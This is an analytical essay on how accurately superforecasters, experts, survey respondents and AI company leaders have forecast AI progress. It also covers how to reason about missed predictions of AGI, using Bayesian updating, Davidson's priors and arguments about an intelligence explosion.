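From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants answered 172 questions, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

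Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but both badly underestimated how well AI would do. The table shows how likely they thought it was that AI would do as well as it did.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
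| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, those forecasts give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

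The experts did better on AI, but perhaps only because experts are optimistic about technology in their own field. Climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but machines removed only 0.01 million.

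Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a cautious forecaster could score well on the tournament as a whole but would have done very badly on the AI questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did no better than continuing the trend.

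### A better year for forecasters

In a survey run by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were very different from the tournament's participants. Most had found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Cotra, whose 2020 model had put transformative AI at about 2050, came third.

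Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at first | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
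| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely difficult maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is much better than the 2022 record, but the respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, and many of them followed AI closely.

The FrontierMath forecast was also less accurate than it looks. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high, because people overreacted to the news. The overall figure was almost perfect because these errors offset each other. An Epoch AI researcher also expected too much, writing in May that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the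 year.

The respondents' forecasts for Cybench were 20 percentage points too low. Some thought the problems sounded hard and did not look at how quickly scores were already rising. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny.

Benchmarks can make a forecast hard to judge. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from January and December of that year are not quite comparable. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

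Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, which is good calibration. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found much worse overconfidence when he asked his readers for 90% ranges about 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them, so he could tell two years before the deadline that his readers were overconfident.

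The AI Digest respondents did worse on questions about the world outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey itself, which gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion when the companies were really earning about $6.4 billion. The median respondent was therefore predicting growth of about 3.4 times. Applied to the right starting figure, that would have given

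$6.4 billion × 3.4 ≈ $22 billion

So the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, overestimating how much concern about technology would grow. At the end of 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Respondents expected that share to be 2% a year later, but it was about 0.6%. A few predicted more than 5%, because they thought job losses and safety worries would soon attract widespread attention.

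Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. On biology, many respondents rightly doubted that AI would invent a new kind of threat, but overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

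### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult. They include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and AI policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

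The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, almost three times as long as the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey did, and they write out their reasons. They still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics:

| FrontierMath score by the end of | Experts | Public | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | About 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | Passed in 2026 |

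The 2025 result was near the top of the range experts thought likely, since the typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41%. The next result was far outside that range. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance that the score would pass 93% by the end of *2030*, and AI passed it more than four years before then.

Some of the reasons experts gave for low forecasts now look wrong. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models could ever excel at complex maths, on the grounds that they reproduce patterns in language. Others thought the fastest progress was already over. One optimist argued that maths suits these models because developers can check answers automatically and reward the right ones, which is close to the explanation most people would give today.

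LEAP's median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts under the question's wording, even though Alpöge guided part of it.

In spring 2026 the panel made another forecast, this time of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. The best model at the time could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By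 then, AI had already made most of the progress predicted for the year.

Panelists also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who last took part in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Several systems had matched the superforecasters by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people's judgement is supposed to matter most.

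An AI system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench has not beaten them, and the test may favour AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that superforecasters who predicted an early AI victory often thought it would mean little. The humans and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one might win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to stress these points, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

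*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a more direct comparison, between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the platform Metaculus. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier, but this time their lead was so small that luck could easily explain it. So the superforecasters' date of 2028 was the closest of the three, but it still looks slightly late.

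### How accurate were the company leaders?

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though "only a little". His rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

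This conclusion suits Todd, who argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of falling for the companies' hype. He is also on the LEAP panel, so he was scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He is open about his misses, but most of them were too cautious, which is the less embarrassing kind of error for someone who had argued that AGI might be close.

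He may have been too hard on himself. He says he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and that this was more optimistic than most. But the LEAP question that Murphy and colleagues reproduce covers 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert's answer for 2025 was 31%, so his 32% was probably for 2025. If so, he missed by about 9 percentage points rather than more than 60.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, but when a score grows by a steady percentage, it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

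A result like Todd's depends heavily on the choice of questions. Most of his examples are about benchmarks and revenue, where nearly everyone guessed too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, less than the two companies were already making in July. Even *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo found too fast on most measures, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

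Company leaders do much worse on a different selection of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that records "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had graded five and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the maths olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company heads: Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts are too few to give a useful percentage, and a collection of the loudest ones will contain many that were too bold.

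The two verdicts also differ because the website counts a late success as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. He would rate a forecast that came true after 14 months instead of six as fairly good, but the website would mark it wrong. The scoring method also affects the success rate of the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true and 13 came partly true, so its success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half.

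Todd worked out his rule of thumb after seeing the results, so it has not yet been tested on new forecasts. It is also lenient. Applied to Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, it would move the deadline from September 2025 to September 2026, and even then the forecast would be right only on a generous reading of its wording.

The rule becomes almost useless for longer forecasts. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, about two years after it made the forecast. If a leader's two years can mean up to six, the forecast could come true as late as early 2031 and still fit the pattern. Todd derived the rule from short-range claims, which don't show that the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast.

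LEAP seems to allow a cleaner comparison between company leaders and other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares the leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029 with a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute initially reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

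That was a mistake, as readers including titotal pointed out. Panelists had predicted what *share of the panel* would decide in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. Someone could be 99% sure that 23% of their colleagues would choose it, just as a pollster can be almost certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote. The institute corrected its wording. Most experts on the panel do expect slower progress than the leaders do, but their answers to this question don't measure how unlikely they think the leaders' forecasts are.

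### Why high scores have changed the economy so little

Todd and most other forecasters predicted in 2025 that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People who expect rapid progress often have to explain why AI hasn't changed the economy more if it can solve maths problems that take experts days.

Older forecasts show the same pattern. Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus tournament that paid prizes for accuracy and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other measures of AI's growth, including the economic ones.

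One reason is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than jobs. RE-Bench, for example, was meant to measure how well AI does AI research. Each problem comes with starting code and a clear way to measure improvement, and the AI rarely has to work on several things at once. Researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and often don't know for weeks whether an idea was any good. The best AI beat the human experts' standard score on RE-Bench in 2025, but Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't mean AI could take over the experts' research.

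Adoption takes time too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that is charging now and will discharge more slowly. He expects some products to spread city by city, with new regulations in each. On this view, a small economic effect today could still be followed by a large one, because the abilities will already be there when companies and governments are ready to use them.

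Revenue is the main exception, because it measures whether people find AI useful enough to pay for, and it grew faster than almost anyone predicted. But it started from very little, and even $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of an American economy of more than $30 trillion. Some of the money also comes from other countries. If that revenue grew 4.8-fold in each of the next two years, as it did in 2025, it would be equivalent to about 7% of the economy. Growth that fast probably can't last, but the example shows why little effect on GDP in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

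Revisions to statistics on AI use at work can change whether a forecast looks too low or too high. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025. Todd gives the result as 5.7% and counts the forecast as another underestimate. However, panelists had been told that the 2024 share was 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. Panelists had therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share grew by only about 40%, and they overestimated how quickly AI would spread through workplaces.

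LEAP's experts expect AI to have modest effects on jobs over the next few years. Their median forecast is that white-collar employment in the United States will grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That would mean millions fewer office jobs than the trend implies, but a much smaller effect than the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei said in May 2025 was possible within one to five years.

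The correct forecasts about GDP and employment don't help much in choosing between forecasters, because people with different AGI timelines made the same ones. Todd, who thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, expected the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and so did people who think AGI is decades away.

### Does short-range accuracy show whom to trust about superintelligence?

Epoch AI compared the AI Digest benchmark forecasts of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly higher, 0.059 against −0.014, on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear about 39% of the time.

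This was a weak test, because 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Those with "long" timelines mostly expected it in the 2030s, and hardly any thought it was fifty years away. The test was also weak because models that do well on one of the five benchmarks tend to do well on the others. A forecaster who correctly guessed that 2025 would be a good year for AI would have scored well on most of them.

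A deeper reason not to expect much difference is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland expected AGI in about 2031 when the survey began, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades. According to Epoch AI, an important difference between them is how far they think progress on benchmarks counts as progress towards HLMI. If they made identical predictions about FrontierMath every year until 2030, nobody could use the results to decide between their AGI timelines.

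They disagree about how quickly AI will learn to do the parts of a job that benchmarks leave out. Short-range questions about real work would be a better test of this disagreement, but forecasters have less data for answering them. That is probably one reason the AI Digest respondents did worse on revenue and public opinion than on benchmarks.

The 2022 tournament had a wider range of participants, and the institute compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so better short-range forecasters were not consistently more optimistic or pessimistic about the long run. But most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI, and an estimate of extinction risk is not a date for AGI, since someone might expect AGI in 2030 and think it will be safe.

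On the AI questions alone, the experts' forecasts up to 2025 were more accurate than the superforecasters'. One of the tournament's open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The experts' better record on AI is some reason to prefer their number, but not a strong one, because it comes from comparing only two groups on four AI results.

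By 2026 the two groups had almost changed places. Both LEAP's superforecasters and its experts thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. If it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Under their demanding test for AGI, a publicly available system must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

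Comparing a forecaster's own short-range and long-range answers can be more useful than ranking people by accuracy. LEAP's experts were shown a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks after another

7 × log₂(8 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 9 months

or around September 2027. But when the institute asked directly about eight-hour tasks, the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters said 2028, which fits their own short-range forecast much better.

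The experts may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026. Or many of them may have answered each question sensibly without comparing their two answers, as people in the earlier surveys seem to have done with tasks and occupations. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who uses the panel's 2050 date for AGI, because a forecast that far ahead can't be tested yet.

AI forecasters might eventually help, since they can answer thousands of questions cheaply and give each the same attention, but their record has the same gap. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how its accuracy declines on other kinds. His example is conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many of the most important forecasts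 about superintelligence are conditional, because they depend on whether governments or companies decide to slow down.

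## What a missed date proves about the next prediction

Nobody has forecast superintelligence correctly yet, but many people have forecast it wrongly, and sceptics often treat those failures as a reason to dismiss the latest dates. The comparison with fusion power is one version of this argument. In full, it goes like this:

1. Predictions that human-level AI or superintelligence is near have always failed.
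2. People are now predicting that it is near.
3. Therefore they will probably be wrong again.

The first statement is true of every such prediction whose date has passed, but only if "near" can mean twenty years or more. Simon and Good both allowed at least sixteen years. The only famous early forecast of general intelligence within a decade is one that Life magazine attributed to Minsky, who disowned it. Most of the failed predictions that allowed only a few years, as today's do, are recent, and the clearest are Musk's.

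### Why no past date has been right

Suppose AGI arrives in March 2028. Someone who reviews the forecasts in February 2028 will find that every one with an earlier date was wrong and that the rest are still open. They would find the same thing if AGI were a century away. Until an event happens, a dated forecast of it can only be wrong or undecided, so we can't tell from an unbroken record of failures whether the event is close.

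Someone who predicts every January that AGI will not arrive that year will be right every time until the year it arrives. Their perfect record up to then doesn't show that their next prediction will be right.

A missed date still provides some evidence, but its strength depends on how much time has passed and how likely the forecasters thought success was in that time. Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to learn from because AI has already reached many of them, so we can see whether those forecasts were too early or too late.

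### Does the new claim repeat an old mistake?

A failed forecast counts more against a new one if both depend on the same mistake. The early forecasters expected too much from chess programs and faster hardware. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives different reasons for expecting superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI research suits today's models because they can check their progress automatically, for example by measuring loss on text the model has not seen. Once AI is good at this research, he expects it to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

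Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is finding measures that an AI can't game. Patel replied that there are plenty, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and that methods that help with one task often help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

Counting Moravec's missed dates doesn't help settle this dispute. But Patel's argument and the old one about chess both rest on the expectation that success at tasks with clear results will spread to other tasks. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. A sceptic who identifies a shared mistake like this has a much better argument than one who only lists failures.

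### Medians that move when nobody changes their mind

Imagine a forecaster who thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived already, has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of getting through n years without it is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to one half when

n = log 0.5 ÷ log 0.8 ≈ 3.1 years

The median is therefore always about three years away, just as a constant 3.4% annual chance always puts it twenty years away. This forecaster predicts 2030 in January 2027 and 2033 in January 2030, without making an error.

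The first comment beneath Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until you get a 1. At the start, you should expect to need 20 rolls. However many rolls have failed, you should still expect to need 20 more, even just before you roll the 1. Another reader replied that a prediction method ought to do better than that. This is fair, because a forecaster can watch AI improve and should learn something from it, whereas earlier rolls of a die don't help you predict the next one.

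A median date can also jump by more than the time that has passed. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 20% in 2028 to 2030, and 40% later. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster drops the first 40% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.6 so that they total 100% again.

| Period | Forecast now | Forecast in January 2028, if AGI has not arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
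| By the end of 2027 | 40% | – |
| 2028 to 2030 | 20% | 33% |
| After 2030 | 40% | 67% |

If the 20% for 2028 to 2030 is spread evenly, the median starts in the middle of 2029. It then moves to some time after 2030. If the 40% for after 2030 is spread evenly over twenty years, the new median is the end of 2035. That is more than six years later, although the forecaster still thinks arrival after 2030 is twice as likely as arrival in 2028 to 2030.

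In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't, their medians could jump by several years in January 2028, and journalists will probably report another embarrassing delay, even though the forecasters had given roughly even odds that it wouldn't arrive by then.

### How much a miss should count

Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic's forecast was a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and his own estimate was 6%. Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Anthropic's view had given that outcome a 50% chance and Greenblatt's had given it 94%. The odds in favour of Anthropic's view should be multiplied by

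0.50 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.53

and its chance of being the better one falls from 50% to about 35%. If powerful AI does arrive, the odds are multiplied by 0.50 ÷ 0.06, or about 8.3, and the chance rises to 89%. A miss would tell us much less than a success, because even the optimist thought a miss was quite likely.

If Anthropic had instead been 95% sure, the multiplier for a miss would be 0.05 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.05, and hardly anyone should go on trusting the forecast. A miss is therefore hard to judge when the forecaster gave a year but no probability.

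Repeated misses add up. If someone says "50% within three years" for ten years running, the chance that AGI fails to arrive in all that time is

0.5^(10/3) ≈ 10%

This could be bad luck, but overconfidence is a likelier explanation. It is easy to exaggerate the evidence for overconfidence, though, by counting the same uneventful year against several forecasts. Someone who made this forecast every January would have made eight that had come due after ten years. Because their three-year periods overlap, the chance of all eight failing through bad luck is higher than the 0.4% that comes from multiplying 0.5 by itself eight times. Long lists of failed predictions can mislead in a similar way. If fifty people had all predicted AGI by 2000, their shared failure would be closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

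A forecaster who admits the possibility of being wrong should respond to a run of misses by moving the date back a long way. Suppose someone starts out undecided between two views, one giving AGI a 20% chance each year and the other 2%. Their median is a little over eight years away. After ten years without AGI, the chance that the faster view is right has fallen from 50% to

0.8¹⁰ ÷ (0.8¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 12%

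and the median is now about 28 years away. Someone who has said "three years" for a decade and still says it therefore needs new evidence. In 2026 there is a good deal of it, but it has to come from what AI can now do, since the old forecast gives no support to the new one.

### Drift in one direction

A coherent forecaster can't expect their own probability to change in a particular direction. If you knew that you would be more doubtful next year, you should be more doubtful now. The table above obeys this rule. The forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. By January 2028 there is a 40% chance that this figure will have risen to 100%, because AGI will have arrived, and a 60% chance that it will have fallen to 33%. On average it doesn't move:

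0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 33% ≈ 60%

The rule applies to probabilities but not to median dates, which tend to move later as long as superintelligence hasn't arrived. A steady drift is therefore evidence of bias only when it is larger than the passing of time would explain.

This makes a long drift towards *earlier* dates especially informative. Lifland moved his median date for AGI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been one in sixteen, and the passage of time without AGI should have pushed his dates later. His original date was probably much too late for the evidence he had, and he corrected it in steps instead of all at once. Since then he has moved his dates in both directions, which is a better sign. Musk's date for something like superintelligence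 slipped from 2025 to 2029, which suggests a bias towards dates that are too early.

In another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader named Sarah, who thought AI was further away than he did, described a similar check on herself. New machine-learning papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. Most people who forecast AI's progress in mathematics since 2022 would fail this test, because nearly all their surprises have been in the same direction.

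### A starting probability from past research

Even if a perfect record of failed predictions is uninformative, seventy years of unsuccessful research must be some evidence about when AGI will arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate how much. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what someone should believe if all they knew was how much effort had gone into AI research and that it hadn't produced AGI.

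1. Treat each year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial that might have succeeded. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures, at the end of 2020, that is 1/66. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, it adds up to 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.
2. Replace the rule's starting point. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success, which implies that AI's founders had even odds of building AGI in their first year. Davidson thought a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was more reasonable, after considering other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300, the chance after n failed years is 1/(300 + n), and AGI by 2036 has a probability of about 4%.
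3. Measure effort in other ways. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the figure to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials.
4. Combine the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

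Past failure makes little difference in this method. When each year counts as one attempt, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance of AGI by less than a fifth, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% would need to have believed, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called the method "useless" because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a probability of its own. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe how probability is spread over the total effort needed, and that other ways would give similar results. But he accepts that people have to choose the starting chance largely by judgement, and his range from 1% to 18% shows how much the result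 depends on that choice.

The estimate also deliberately ignores what AI can do, which, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, is the main difference from Cotra's 2020 model. Spread over 16 years, its 8% chance of AGI is about half a percent a year. Raising the chance for 2027 to 50% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if AGI were going to arrive that year as if it were not. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very surprising if AGI were a century away, but not if it were ten years away, so it does more to rule out very late dates than to single out 2027.

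### Inventions that experts thought were far away

Yudkowsky wrote his essay against people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was close before working on its dangers. Its title alludes to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until AGI exists.

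He also thinks that experts are poor judges of when an invention is close. Someone who doesn't know how to build a thing will feel that it is far away, and will feel the same whether it is fifty years off or two. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, looked more closely at Yudkowsky's main historical examples and found each of them less clear than it seems:

| Expert | Forecast | What happened | Aird's doubt |
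| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight was fifty years away | He and his brother flew in 1903 | The source is Wright's own later account of a private remark |
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Energy from splitting atoms was "moonshine" | Leo Szilard soon conceived of the nuclear chain reaction | The remark provoked Szilard's idea, and Rutherford may not have meant it |
| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | 90% sure that a uranium chain reaction was impossible | He produced one in 1942 | Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten |

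Aird's more important objection is that these cases aren't a random sample. People looking for spectacular mistakes could probably find a few whether experts were right 99% or 1% of the time. Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases can be informative if there are few to pick from. If there have been only 100 technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then the chance of another such surprise is at least 2%.

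A collection of failed AI predictions doesn't by itself show whether the next one will fail. *Not even wrong*, an essay on predicting technology, makes a similar point that you can't tell whether an invention will succeed from the fact that people dismissed it as a toy. People dismissed aircraft, cars and telephones that way, but also plenty of things that never became anything more.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently called claims that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", partly because nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that if we could predict an invention only once we knew how to make it, we could hardly predict any. He is right, but removing a reason to rule out 2030 doesn't make the date likely.

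At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky tested their confidence by asking for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. AI was then scoring 50–60% on them, and within months it had reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but by a smaller margin.

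People who expect AGI soon should also name what AI must be able to do by next summer if they are right, as Greenblatt did on Anthropic's behalf.

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't support any particular near date. He doubted that anyone could confidently time an invention more than a year or two ahead, and suspected that the best forecasters of the past had said an invention could come tomorrow or could be decades away. Wright and Fermi are also poor parallels for today's situation, because they were too pessimistic about machines they went on to build themselves, whereas the people building AI now give some of the earliest dates.

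### Sceptics who don't rely on missed dates

The philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he begins from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. People who expect superintelligence within a few years, and a transformed world soon after, are predicting the largest and fastest change in human history. Such changes are rare, so he gives this one a low initial probability, as Davidson does.

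Unlike many sceptics, Williams accepts that the forecasting record on AI's abilities seems to favour his opponents. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, become superintelligent more unevenly and change the world more gradually than enthusiasts expect. He calls none of them conclusive. His conclusion is moderate, but another missed date would hardly strengthen or weaken it.

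AI already helps to improve AI, but the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, an improvement worth 10 points would help researchers find another 1 or 2, each later round would add a tenth to a fifth as much as the one before, and the total would level off at about 11 to 12.5. AI's help would make progress faster, but wouldn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

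Naam's reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A doubling isn't a runaway explosion, though, and if Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused much of it, the feedback could still be as weak as Naam thinks. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

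*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports part of his case mathematically. For growth to approach infinity at a fixed date, the time between one AI and the better AI it helps to build must shrink rapidly towards zero. That can't happen if training and testing a new model always takes at least a few weeks. Growth could still be faster than exponential, however, and superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth.

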